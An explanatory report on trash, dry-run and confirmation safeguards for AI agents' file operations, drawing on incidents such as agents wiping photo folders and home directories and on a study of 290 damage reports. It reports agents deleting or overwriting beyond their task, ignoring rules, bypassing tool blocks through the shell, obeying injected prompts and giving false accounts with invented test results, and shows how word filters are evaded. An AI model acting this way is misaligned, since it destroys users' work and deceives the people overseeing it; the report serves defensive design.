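# Dry runs, trash and confirmation as safeguards on AI agents' file operations

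## How AI agents change files, and what goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run programs and choose its next step from the results. An agent running on someone's own computer normally has that person's permissions, so it can delete, overwrite or move any file that person could. Some of the resulting losses are permanent. A safety wrapper is code that intercepts the agent's file operations and can change, delay or refuse them. Most wrappers move deleted files to the trash, do a dry run (which reports what would change without changing anything), or ask for confirmation.

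In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov nearly lost 15 years of photos after asking Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop. The computer had a trash folder and cloud storage, and the agent asked before deleting. According to Davidov's post on X, quoted in The Indian Express's *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he gave it. A folder with all the pictures his wife had taken on her camera over those years then disappeared. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes a screenshot in which Claude explained that its script had run `rm -rf` on a folder that was supposed to be separate and empty but was the existing photos directory.

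`rm` is the Unix command for removing files. With `-r` it removes a directory and everything inside, and `-f` turns off confirmation prompts. The script could have tested its assumption safely with `rmdir`, which removes only empty directories and would have stopped with an error.

Davidov looked in the trash and found nothing, because the agent had worked through the terminal. iCloud had already synced the new folder structure. His wife had no Time Machine backup, and disk recovery tools found nothing. He then called Apple, whose staff pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, and he began to recover the photos. Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* states that files can't be recovered after 30 days or once a user has permanently removed them. The feature would therefore not have helped if the family had noticed the loss in late March.

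The whole account rests on Davidov's post and screenshot. *Incident 1441* in the AI Incident Database dates the event to 7 February 2026 and treats it as an allegation. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photos at over 15,000, a figure absent from the post as quoted. The published accounts don't establish whether Cowork asked a second time before it ran the script. Davidov remembers approving only the removal of some temporary files.

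### From a request to a changed file

A language model only produces text, and a program called the agent harness turns that text into action. Products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each include a harness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that follows. The user starts a session in a project directory and types a request. The harness passes the request to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness may ask the user to approve the call. It then runs the tool and returns the output to the model, which issues the next call. This agent loop can repeat hundreds of times before the task ends.

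AI agents access files through built-in file tools and a shell tool. The harness implements the built-in tools, which perform operations such as reading, searching or editing a file, so it can identify the operation and the path before it acts. The shell tool runs any command line the model writes. If that line is `python3 cleanup.py`, the harness can tell that a Python script will run, but it has no direct information about what the script will do to the files.

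Agents mostly delete files with shell commands. Zhong and colleagues list the built-in tools of six major harnesses, and only Cursor's list includes a tool named for deleting files, though a patch tool like the one in Codex can also remove them. In the other five, an agent will usually clear out a folder with a shell command.

A wrapper can sit at five places along this route.

| Place | What the wrapper works on | Example |
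|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The model's choice of action | A rules file in the project that forbids `rm` |
| Tool implementation | A known operation on a known path | An edit tool that saves the old version before it writes |
| Hook before the call | The tool call as text, including any shell command | A program that Claude Code starts through its PreToolUse setting |
| Replaced command | The arguments of one program | A substitute `rm` that moves files to the trash |
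| Filesystem | Each read, write or removal, whichever program makes it | A layer that stores changes separately from the real files |

An instruction is the easiest of these to add, but nothing enforces it. In one of the complaints that Zhong and colleagues collected, a Claude Code subscriber who had written a 400-line rules file and 24 hooks still documented five recurring ways in which the model broke the rules after reading and acknowledging them. A wrapper further down the table can detect more reliably what is happening to the files, but has less information about why. The filesystem receives the same request, apart from the path, whether an agent is deleting a temporary file or a wedding photo. The places also differ in coverage, which is the share of destructive operations that pass through the safeguard.

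### What each operation does to the data

On Unix-like systems, including Linux and macOS, a file's name is separate from its contents. A directory entry links the name to the data, and one file may have several names. To delete a file, `rm` uses a system call (a request to the core of the operating system) that removes one name. According to the Linux man-pages project's *unlink(2)* (2026), the system deletes the file itself and frees its space for reuse only when no names remain and no running program has it open.

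Overwriting a file erases its old contents but keeps its name. A program that rewrites a file usually opens it with a flag called O_TRUNC, which cuts the existing file to length zero before anything new is written. *O_TRUNC Flag Behaviour*, from Open Education Hub, equates this with deleting the previous content. The loss is harder to spot than a deletion because the folder looks the same afterwards and the old contents do not go to the trash. In a case collected by Zhong and colleagues, the coding agent Cline tried to add one variable to a project's `.env` file, where passwords and keys are usually kept, but it replaced the whole file and destroyed every other credential in it.

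Truncation can also delete only part of a file. The call sets the file to an exact length and discards any data beyond it, according to the Linux Programmer's Manual's *TRUNCATE(2)*. A Codex user lost 3,000 lines when the agent truncated a file at the wrong point. The editor's revert button failed, and the user rebuilt the text from the conversation history.

Renaming, which is also how programs move files, can destroy data as well. If a file already has the target name, the system replaces it in a single step and raises no error, although a rename onto a non-empty directory fails. The Linux man-pages project's *rename(2)* (2025) documents a flag, RENAME_NOREPLACE, that makes the call fail if the target exists, but the calling program has to set it. A rename also cannot cross from one mounted filesystem to another, so programs move a file between disks by copying it and then deleting the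 original, which loses data if the copy is faulty. Cowork once did this with 110 legal documents stored in iCloud. The files on the local disk were zero-byte placeholders, and Cowork copied these before deleting the originals.

It is hard to predict how much of the old data stays on the disk after any of this. According to Computer Hope's *Linux rm command*, a deletion usually leaves the data unchanged but without a name, and later writes may take its space. GNU coreutils, the package that supplies the standard Linux versions of such commands, includes `shred`, which overwrites files to make them unrecoverable. Its manual page, GNU coreutils' *SHRED(1)* (2026), cautions that this method depends on the disk writing new data over the old. That is common, but many platforms work differently, and backups may hold further copies. For `rm`, GNU coreutils notes that someone with enough expertise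 or time might recover some of the contents, though Davidov's recovery tools found none.

The trash is a feature of the file manager, the graphical program in which people click on files, and these system calls don't use it. Scripting OS X's *Terminal Primer* (2017) explains that on a Mac, the Finder moves a deleted file into a hidden directory called `~/.Trash`, where it stays until the user empties the trash. Ubuntu's *Delete files and folders* describes the same arrangement on a Linux desktop, where an Undo button also appears for a few seconds and users must confirm a permanent deletion. Developers built these protections for people using a graphical desktop. `rm` makes the system call directly, so an agent that works through a shell gets none of them.

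### The study of 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Iowa State University and Microsoft Research made the first systematic study of such damage. They gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users publicly report software bugs, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports concern 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

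The researchers first read 100 reports by hand and drew up definitions for the labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports, with the 100 hand-labelled ones as a check, and the researchers refined the definitions as they reviewed its output. In describing their method, they don't report how often the agent's labels matched their own, so small differences between categories deserve little weight.

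The reports consist of 158 incidents, in which someone suffered confirmed harm; 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a working attack; and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws without a demonstrated impact. The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports where the answer was unknown.

Writes caused the damage in 44% of cases, deletions in 39%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys in 17%. A wrapper that guards only against deletion therefore does not prevent the largest group, harmful writes. In 42% of reports the harm reached beyond the project directory, to system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) or secrets (13%). Git, the version control system most programmers use to restore earlier versions of their work, does not normally track those places.

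In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the loss was unrecoverable. It was total in 23% of cases and partial in 17%, such as a day's work that the user had not yet committed to Git. Another 31% were easy to reverse, and 29% took substantial effort, for example restoring from backups. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, with invented test results or recovery steps. Most users (83%) noticed the problem at once, 10% found out later, and 8% were still unaware when someone else, typically a security researcher, described it.

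For causes the researchers went back to all 290 reports and asked what the model, the harness and the user had each contributed.

| Role | Reports | Causes within the role |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), unfollowed instructions (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrail failures (147), rigid policy (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), uninformative approval requests (31) |

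The three totals add up to 491, so a typical loss has more than one cause. Wrong actions by the model include pursuing the wrong goal (76 reports) and acting on more files than it should (50). In one case of the first kind, an agent deleted files it was supposed to archive. In one of the second, a user asked Copilot to delete the files it had created, and Copilot deleted all the project's code. Another 27 reports involve botched commands. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads "~" as that directory. Among the unfollowed instructions, 38 reports concern rules the model ignored, and 28 concern rules that dropped out of its working memory when the harness condensed a long session. Prompt injection means the model obeyed text that an attacker had hidden in a web page or file.

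The most common guardrail failure on the harness side, found in 77 reports, is what Zhong and colleagues call the shell loophole. The harness blocks an operation in its built-in tools, but the agent does the same thing with a shell command. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's wording but not its effect. In 41, a sandbox, which confines a program to certain files, either blocked legitimate commands or left the agent free to damage whatever was inside.

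Many of the 218 reports in the harness total complain of too much protection, including several from Windows users whose Codex extension kept asking about every file edit after they had chosen to allow all of them. Others are feature requests. These are real defects, and Zhong and colleagues argue that they push people to switch protection off, but none of them directly caused anyone to lose a file, so the total is not a count of losses that a better harness would have stopped.

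### What the sample cannot show

The study can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody has published a count of sessions that ended without it. These products have millions of users, so 158 confirmed incidents in two years could mean that losses are rare or that few victims write about them in public. Some reports also represent more than one event. One user reported that the Codex app for Windows had deleted more than 370 GB, and at least eight others said the same had happened to them.

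The percentages also depend on which incidents people report. Someone who reverses a bad edit with one Git command has little reason to file a complaint, so the 40% unrecoverable share is probably too high for agent mistakes in general. Unnoticed damage also goes unreported, which has the opposite effect on that share. The ranking of products doesn't show their relative safety either, because a harness with many users and a busy public issue tracker will collect more reports than an equally dangerous one without them.

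The collection contains very few cases in which a safeguard worked. In one, Copilot proposed deleting an entire folder when the user had asked it to move a file, and the permission prompt stopped it. Thousands of similar cases may have gone unreported. The collection is therefore good evidence of how losses happen, but weak evidence of how often they happen or which safeguard prevents the most.

Losses continued after the study's cut-off in March 2026. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude test a safeguard against dangerous deletions. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the safeguard correctly marked his home directory as off limits, but the test's cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. He recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other remnants. In another case,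 a cleanup by Claude Code followed 614 Windows junctions, which are folders that point to another location, into a developer's working files. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, it deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored copies Git could have restored them from.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to find his current syllabus and a year of notes deleted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude recovered his files from Dropbox. Like Davidov, he relied on a storage service that kept old data for a while, which neither agent had arranged.

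Proposals for more deliberate safeguards fall into four groups. The first would turn every deletion into a move to the trash, so that mistakes can be reversed quickly and nobody has to predict which deletions are mistakes. The second would use a dry run to show the user or the agent which files will be affected before anything changes. The third would require a person or a classifier (a model trained to sort requests into safe and unsafe) to approve risky operations before they run. The fourth would build the protection into the filesystem. Zhong and colleagues did this with YoloFS, which keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user commits them.

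## The case for moving files to the trash

Interface designers argued for moving files to the trash in the 2000s, before AI agents, as a way to keep people from destroying their own work with a careless click.

In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in *A List Apart*, the designer Aza Raskin begins his argument with habit. People who often close windows learn to close one and click "OK" in a single movement. The habit is useful because "OK" is nearly always the right answer, but when it is wrong, they have already clicked it before thinking about the question.

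Raskin doubts that a better warning would help, because people want to get rid of a louder one faster. The game Guild Wars prevented reflexive dismissal by making players type a character's name before deleting it. Raskin objects that the typing takes up attention that should go to the decision, and that it would be unbearable for anything people do often. Raskin would instead drop the warning and keep the data, as Gmail did. Gmail showed an Undo link after a deletion and kept the message in the trash in case the user changed their mind later. Google Calendar only asked whether the user was sure, and after deleting the wrong event, Raskin sometimes could not work out which one it had been.

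Platt's *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* argues that repairing the few real mistakes takes less effort than interrupting everyone with a confirmation box every time. The boxes are nearly always false alarms, so people stop reading them. Platt, who taught programming at Harvard, had never seen anyone click "No". Platt thinks the worst boxes are those that guard actions that are already reversible, such as moving a file to the Recycle Bin. In a system with proper undo, emptying the bin is the only destructive operation left. Platt would require a gesture used for nothing else to empty it or, better, let the bin erase old files on a timer.

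Neither essay contains measurements. Both rely on familiar experience, and some readers of A List Apart objected. One had just deleted a phone contact by scrolling a line too far, with no warning and no undo, and thought even a warning would be better than nothing. Another complained that the article ignored privacy, storage and development time. A third asked what undo should do in a shared document when someone else has typed in the meantime. That objection is stronger now because a user and an agent often edit the same files.

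### Why the argument carries over to agents

Approving an agent's commands is the kind of repetitive task Raskin had in mind. Zhong and colleagues collected one complaint about Claude repeatedly running `rm -rf` on configuration files during a pair-programming session. The user had approved every command without reading the prompts.

Agents add a reason that the designers did not have: a confirmation halts the agent until somebody answers, and people often use agents so that they can do something else. Moving files to the trash lets the agent keep working and keeps its mistakes repairable. *GoEX* (2024) generalizes this as post-facto validation, in which the agent acts and the user then checks the effects and rolls back the bad ones. The paper proposes a runtime, a program in which the agent's actions run, with built-in undo and ways to confine damage. Results are often easier to judge than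 commands. Few people could have found the fault in the script that deleted Davidov's family photos, but anyone would notice that the photos were gone.

Platt's remark that undo lets people learn a program by trying things also applies to agents. An agent can move a folder to the trash, run the tests, find that something needed the folder and put it back.

When an agent destroys a user's work, the user may not be watching and may notice much later. An Undo link that disappears after a few seconds would not help then, but a trash that keeps files for weeks might. In the comments on Raskin's article, a defender of undo wrote that undoing the last action is enough because people who destroy their own work almost always realise it within a second or two. That assumption doesn't apply well to damage done by an agent.

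### How a program puts a file in the trash

Most Linux desktops share one trash format, which Ramendik, Faure and colleagues (2014) wrote for freedesktop.org, a project that publishes common standards for those desktops. The user's main trash directory is normally `~/.local/share/Trash`. Inside it, `files` holds the removed items and `info` holds a short text file about each one. Trashing an item goes like this:

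1. The program works out the item's full path and checks that the user has permission to delete it.
2. It chooses a trash directory, preferably on the same volume (a disk or partition with its own filesystem). A second disk or a USB stick can have its own, called `.Trash-1000` for the user whose numeric ID is 1000.
3. It picks a name that no other trashed item has and creates the info file under that name. It uses a flag, O_EXCL, that makes the call fail if the name already exists, in which case it tries another. Two programs that trash a `notes.txt` at the same moment therefore produce two separate entries.
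4. It records the original path and the date and time of deletion in the info file.
5. It moves the item into `files`. Within one volume this is a rename, so a folder moves with all its contents and nothing needs copying.

The program writes the info file before it moves the original, so a crash between the two steps leaves the original in place and only a stray info file in the trash. If it moved the original first, a crash could leave a file in the trash with no record of where it came from, which the specification classes as an emergency.

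To restore an item, the program reads the old path from the info file and moves the item back there. It must not infer the path from the item's name in the trash, which may have changed. Restoring can overwrite another file that now has the old path. *trash-cli*, a set of commands for this format, has an `--overwrite` option for this case, and its documentation shows an old version of a file replacing a newer one. An agent should therefore check the destination before restoring anything.

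Some volumes have no usable trash. The program may then copy the file to the home trash, which can be slow, or refuse to trash it. If it refuses, it must warn the user and must not erase the file without the user's confirmation.

On a Mac, a program can move a file to the trash by calling Apple's *trashItem(at:resultingItemURL:)*, which returns the item's new location because its name may change. In *Trash support*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer advises attempting the move and handling any failure rather than trying to predict whether the call will work. Cloud folders can follow their own rules, and security software can block individual moves, so one success doesn't guarantee the next. The engineer says the typical fallback is to ask the user and then delete the file immediately. That is reasonable when a person is present, but an unattended agent has nobody to ask.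 *omamori 0.3.1*, a Mac tool that guards against destructive commands from AI agents, has a safer fallback: if the move fails, it refuses to run the original deletion.

The Mac's record of the old path is less dependable than the Linux one. The Finder has a Put Back command that returns an item to its original folder. Rantakari's *trash*, a command-line tool that predates agents, uses a lower-level system call by default. Rantakari advises users who want to be sure Put Back will work to add the `-F` option, which has the Finder move the files. Since version 15, macOS has included its own `trash` command. Apple's *TRASH(8)* (2023) documents an option that makes this command exit with an error if any move fails. It would be safer for a wrapper on a Mac to log both the old path and the new location itself.

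Windows keeps two files for each item in the Recycle Bin. According to *Windows.Forensics.RecycleBin*, in the documentation for the forensic tool Velociraptor, a file with a name starting with `$R` holds the contents, and a matching `$I` file holds the original path and deletion time. Programmers can easily bypass the bin by accident. Microsoft's *SHFILEOPSTRUCTA structure (shellapi.h)* states that if a program passes a file name without its full path, the file doesn't go to the Recycle Bin, even if the program has set the flag that requests undo. Agents routinely use relative paths such as `src/old.py`, so a Windows wrapper has to expand them to full paths first. The wrapper can also set a flag that makes Windows warn before it permanently destroys a file. Since Windows 8, a newer interface has had a separate flag for sending deleted files to the bin, according to Microsoft's *IFileOperation::SetOperationFlags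 method (shobjidl_core.h)*.

### A folder deletion from start to finish

Suppose an agent is tidying a website project in `/home/ana/site` on a Linux computer where a wrapper has replaced `rm`. The agent runs `rm -rf drafts`. The trash already contains a different folder called `drafts`, which Ana put there last week.

The wrapper expands the name to `/home/ana/site/drafts` and confirms that the folder is on the same volume as Ana's home trash. The name `drafts.trashinfo` already exists, so the wrapper creates `drafts_1.trashinfo` and writes three lines into it:

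```
[Trash Info]
Path=/home/ana/site/drafts
DeletionDate=2026-12-04T15:42:10
```

It then renames the folder to `~/.local/share/Trash/files/drafts_1`. As far as the project is concerned, `drafts` no longer exists.

The model chooses its next step from the message a command returns. Ordinary `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds. *Safe-RM*, a replacement for `rm` aimed at coding agents, prints a line for each item, and in its format the agent would receive `TRASHED: drafts/ (recoverable)`. The agent can then tell the user that the folder still exists, but the message doesn't include instructions for restoring it. A more useful message would be "Moved /home/ana/site/drafts to the trash as drafts_1. Use trash-restore to put it back."

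An hour later, Ana asks what happened to the March draft. By now the harness may have condensed the session and lost the message. The agent can still run `trash-list`, a trash-cli command that prints each item's deletion date and original path, and find the entry for that afternoon. It can then restore the folder, even if no one recognised the deletion as a mistake when it happened.

### An instruction, a replaced command or a hook

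The simplest way to introduce this default is to put it in the model's instructions. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, a file of standing instructions for the open-source personal agent, includes the line "Prefer `trash` over `rm` - recoverable beats gone forever." Another line instructs the agent to confirm destructive or irreversible actions that the user didn't request. If the user requested a deletion and the agent picks the wrong folder, the agent has no reason to confirm, but the preference for the trash still applies. An instruction can also influence every method of deletion, including a Python script that the model writes itself, but it works only if the model follows it.

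Replacing the delete command protects files even if the model ignores instructions not to delete them. *recycle* is a Mac tool that its developer recommends as a safety net for coding agents. The user makes `rm` an alias for a program that has the Finder move files to the trash, so the Finder's Put Back command can restore them. Another tool, omamori, puts substitutes for `rm` and four other commands ahead of the real ones in the shell's search path. Each substitute checks for an environment variable such as `CLAUDECODE=1`, which Claude Code sets for the commands it starts. If the substitute finds no such variable, it runs the real command, because a person probably typed it.

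The developer of trash-cli once thought it a good idea to make `rm` an alias for `trash-put` but now advises against it. The two commands take similar arguments but behave differently. `rm` won't delete a directory unless the user adds `-r`, whereas `trash-put` accepts one without any option. If an agent mistakes a directory for a file, `rm` returns an error, which might prompt the agent to look again, while `trash-put` appears to succeed. A good replacement therefore has to return errors where `rm` does. Even then, it has no effect on programs that delete files without calling `rm`.

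Some safer versions of `rm` don't use the trash. An older, unrelated program also called safe-rm only blocks the deletion of protected paths. In *Option to move files to `~/.local/share/Trash/`*, the program's developer says it is meant for every machine and should interfere only to prevent a disaster, and calls moving files to the trash a valid but different use.

A hook can block a deletion and tell the agent to use the trash instead. *Protecting Against Autonomous Agent rm -rf Commands*, by nateberkopec, gives a short Python hook that Claude Code runs before each shell command. If the command contains `rm -rf` or `rm -fr`, the hook exits with an error code that blocks it and returns the message "Refusing to run `rm -rf`. Use `trash` instead." The agent then has to issue a second command, but it knows what happened to the files and can report it correctly. An earlier version silently changed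 the command to `trash`, until an update apparently broke it. The published hook does not block `rm notes.txt`. Its developer also locks the hook file so that only the computer's administrator account can remove it, in case an agent tries.

For an agent working unattended, the best of these options looks like replacing `rm` with a command that moves files to the trash and prints a clear message. An agent whose deletion appears to have worked has no reason to look for a workaround, whereas one whose deletion is refused may try another route, as agents did in the shell loophole cases. The written instruction is still worth adding because it takes only one line and can cover deletions that don't use `rm`.

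### Saving work before other commands destroy it

The same idea applies to commands that destroy data without deleting a file. `git reset --hard` returns a project to a committed version and discards any uncommitted changes. Agents use it to get back to a clean state after a failed attempt, but it can erase the user's edits along with the agent's. *omamori 0.10.5* runs `git stash`, which saves the uncommitted changes inside the repository, before allowing the reset. The agent still gets a clean state, and the user can restore the changes.

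omamori does this for only two of the seven kinds of command on its default list, recursive `rm` and the hard reset. It blocks the other five outright. Among them are `git clean --force`, which deletes files that Git isn't tracking, and `find -delete`. A tool could move those files to the trash as well, so here the limit lies in what the developer has built. A forced push, which omamori also blocks, overwrites history in a repository that is usually on another computer, and no local trash can save that.

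### Overwrites, scripts and build artefacts

Even a perfect trash system would not protect against harmful writes, because overwritten and truncated files never reach the trash. Harmful writes were the most common kind of damage in the study by Zhong and colleagues.

Supporters of undo reply that the harness should save a copy before each write. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, that does so. It logs every file that its tools create, modify or delete, and a single command undoes the latest operation. When the log is full, the oldest entries are dropped, but the paper reports that users rarely need to go back more than about a dozen operations. Because the log covers only OpenDev's own tools, OpenDev also uses Git to record the state of the project at each step that modifies files.

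Restoring a saved copy is safe only if nobody has changed the file since. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compared three ways of undoing an agent's edits to small text files, in 48 combinations of file, scenario and method. In two of the scenarios, another person edited the file after the agent did. Restoring the saved copy unconditionally brought back the original bytes but erased the other person's work in both. The second method restored the copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. The third merged the versions, keeping the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs and leaving overlapping edits for someone to resolve. The files were local and made for the test, and nobody wrote to them during recovery. The results still answer the question a reader asked Raskin about shared documents, by showing that undo needs a check for later changes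 and sometimes needs a person to choose.

Scripts that delete files usually work just as well if they move the files to the trash instead. A script that replaces `output/` with a new folder only needs the name to be free, and moving the old folder to the trash frees it. The trash is not enough when a script has to free disk space or remove a secret. Trashed files still take up space, and Ramendik and colleagues concede that having to delete files and then empty the trash confuses inexperienced users, who wonder what is filling the disk. A trashed `.env` file keeps its passwords and access rights, so any program running as the same user, including the agent, can still read it.

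The usual remedy is a retention period, after which the trash erases the file. Safe-RM's sample configuration sets it to 30 days, and trash-cli's documentation shows how to schedule a daily clean-up with the same limit. Thirty days is a long time to keep a leaked password but may be too short for photos that nobody looks at until the next holiday. Secrets need a command that permanently erases them, which the user can run or approve separately.

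Emptying the trash needs its own protection. Platt wanted it to require a gesture that people use for nothing else. But once `rm` is an alias for the recycle tool, an agent can empty the trash with the same command it uses for routine deletions, because `rm --empty` permanently erases everything there. An agent asked to free up space would have a plausible reason to run it. Wrappers should leave emptying to the user or to a timer.

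Build artefacts, which are files a program can regenerate, such as compiled code or downloaded libraries, cause a more mundane problem because coding agents delete them constantly. The Apple engineer warns developers that users can't find anything useful in a trash that contains 10,000 tiny files, and suggests trashing a single dated folder instead. That helps when the agent deletes a whole directory, but less when it deletes files one at a time.

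Both Safe-RM and omamori can skip the trash for known artefacts. Safe-RM permanently deletes folders called `node_modules`, `dist` or `build`, and files ending in `.pyc` or `.log`. omamori has an optional setting that only logs the deletion of folders such as `target/` and `node_modules/`, while refusing to delete `src/`, `.git/` or `.env`. This keeps the trash usable, but it gives up part of the original advantage, that nobody had to predict which deletions were mistakes. A `.log` file may be the only record of a month-long experiment, and people put hand-written files in folders called `build`. omamori reduces the risk by resolving links to the real path before it compares names and by keeping a fixed list of paths that it never treats as replaceable. Moving artefacts to the trash like everything else and erasing them after a day would avoid the guess, but would use some disk space.

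### What has been measured

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of agents with and without a trash default. Tool developers offer tests of their own rules and anecdotes from daily use. The omamori documentation presents its anecdotes as snapshots of one developer's setup, not as a benchmark.

The closest evidence is a simulation by Waghmare and Sufi that used saved copies. They took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on two sets of test tasks, and calculated where a safety gate would have asked for approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times. They then let the agent proceed without asking wherever a saved copy could exactly restore a private file. Of the 59 times an agent had added text to a file, 15 met these conditions, and the simulation restored all 15 exactly.

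In the simulation, a trash default saved ordinary users one prompt, reducing the total from 1,904 to 1,903. It also removed 14 prompts from runs in which the testers had planted an attacker's instructions, where a pause for approval might have been useful. The test tasks mostly involve things like banking, travel bookings and customer service, with few file operations, so a trash default could save far more prompts for someone whose agent reorganises folders all day. The simulation still gives reason to doubt the strong form of Platt's claim, that confirmation should not exist anywhere. Most of the actions that triggered a prompt were not changes to private files, and a copy on the user's disk could not have reversed them.

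## The case for a dry run first

A dry run gives someone a chance to notice a mistake while the files are still in place, whereas moving files to the trash makes the mistake repairable afterward. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. In the explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Claude identified the problem as the `~/` at the end, which refers to the user's entire home directory. Those two characters are easy to overlook after three ordinary project folders. A dry run would have listed the user's documents, photos and settings among the files to be removed, which would have been much harder to overlook.

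A preview also works for operations that never put anything in the trash. For an edit, it can show a diff of the lines that would be removed and added. For a move, it can list each old path beside the new one and mark any existing file that the move would replace. When Cline replaced a whole `.env` file to add one variable, a diff would have shown every other credential as a deleted line. Covering these operations is a large part of the case for a dry run, because harmful writes outnumbered deletions in the study by Zhong and colleagues.

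Both the user and the agent can read the preview. Claude assumed that the folder with Davidov's family photos was empty, and a listing would have shown that it wasn't before the script ran, even with nobody at the computer.

### Dry runs before AI agents

Programmers have used dry runs for decades. `make`, which has built software from source files since the 1970s, has an option, `-n`, that prints commands instead of running them, although GNU's version still runs any line marked with a plus sign. The copying program `rsync` can delete files at the destination, and its `--dry-run` option lists the planned transfers and deletions. By default, `git clean` deletes nothing unless the user adds `-f`, and `-n` prints the list of files it would delete. In Microsoft's PowerShell, many commands accept `-WhatIf` and then describe each change without making it.

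Terraform, a tool for managing servers and other cloud infrastructure, made the preview a normal step. `terraform plan` compares the user's description of the infrastructure with what exists and lists everything Terraform would create, change or destroy. The user can save that plan and apply it later, but Terraform rejects it if its record of the infrastructure has changed in the meantime.

These programs preview their own work, but an agent harness has to provide previews for many different tools, including some without a built-in preview.

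### A preview option inside the tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents use tools from separate programs called servers. One of the best-known servers gives agents access to files. Its documentation, reproduced in Archestra's *Filesystem MCP Server*, describes an `edit_file` tool that takes a path and a list of replacements, each with the old text and the new. If the agent sets `dryRun` to true, the server returns a diff without changing the file. The documentation recommends doing this before every edit, but `dryRun` is off by default, so an agent that omits it changes the file immediately.

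Glama, a directory of MCP servers, shows code from a different filesystem server with the same option. The function reads the file, makes the replacements on a copy in memory and stops with an error if it can't find the old text. It then builds the diff, and finally checks `dryRun` to determine whether to write the result to disk. A preview and a real edit are otherwise identical, so the diff is accurate for the file as it was when the function read it.

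This kind of tool also gives some protection if the file changes between the preview and the edit. To apply the replacements, the agent has to send them again, and the function starts from the file's current contents. If somebody has rewritten the passage in the meantime, the old text no longer matches and the edit fails. Changes to other parts of the file are kept.

The server's other tools have no dry-run option. `write_file` replaces an entire file, and the documentation only advises caution. An agent that can't get an edit to match may rewrite the whole file with `write_file` instead, without a preview. `move_file` has no preview either, though it fails if the destination already exists. Anthropic (2026) lists both tools in a Claude extension that runs on version 2026.7.4 of this server.

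### A proxy that returns a simulated success

Foreguard adds previews to tools that don't have them. It is a proxy, a program that handles the messages between the agent and an MCP server. Foreguard forwards calls to tools that only read. If a tool would change something, Foreguard instead logs the call, prints a preview and returns a message reporting a dry-run success. The server never receives the call, and the agent carries on with its plan.

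In the documentation's example, an agent proposes a change to `config.toml`. Foreguard compares the current version with the proposed one and shows that `host = "localhost"` would become `host = "0.0.0.0"`. The new setting usually makes a program reachable from other computers, so a user may well want to know about it. For a deletion, Foreguard shows what the user would lose.

To do this, Foreguard has to work out which tools write. It assumes a tool writes unless its name is clearly read-only, and it scans the whole name so that `get_and_delete` doesn't pass as a read. It also inspects the arguments, because a tool called `fetch` can send a request to delete something. Server developers can label a tool as read-only, but Foreguard ignores that label on a tool called `delete_file`.

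Foreguard's developer tested the name check on 98 tools from ten servers. The tools' own developers had labelled 63 of them as read-only or writing, and the check agreed with 51 of those labels. The other 12 were tools labelled read-only that Foreguard would have blocked. It never classed a labelled writing tool as read-only. This is encouraging, but it assumes that the labels are right and leaves out the 35 unlabelled tools.

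After the session, the user can review the log and have Foreguard send the recorded writes to the server exactly as the agent made them. Foreguard requires confirmation for each write unless the user turns that off. Another setting makes it pause at each write during the session and execute it on the server if the user approves.

### A mode that blocks the write tools

*Claude::Agent::DryRun*, a Perl module for developers of Claude agents, blocks calls inside the harness. In dry-run mode, it blocks Claude's built-in tools for writing and editing files and sends the developer's program a description of each blocked call. Tools for reading files and searching the web work as usual.

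Shell commands are harder to classify, so by default the module runs only those on a list of permitted commands. An older setting instead searches each command for suspicious words, but the documentation explains that this fails easily. For example, the shell turns `$(echo rm) -rf` into `rm -rf` only after the search has finished. The documentation warns in capital letters that dry-run mode is not a security boundary.

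The module lets tools from MCP servers through by default, because it can't tell which of them write. A developer who connects the MCP filesystem server and turns on dry-run mode could therefore find that the module blocks Claude's own write tool but lets the server's `write_file` replace a real file. To prevent this, the developer has to list each such tool by name in a setting. Foreguard's default is better for anything described as a dry run, because blocking a harmless read by mistake wastes some time, but the user can lose a file if an unknown write gets through.

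### How closely a preview matches the real run

The fidelity of a dry run is how closely its report matches what the real run does. *Faithful Dry Run*, from Agent-First CLI's design principles for command-line tools, recommends that each tool state its level of fidelity in its output.

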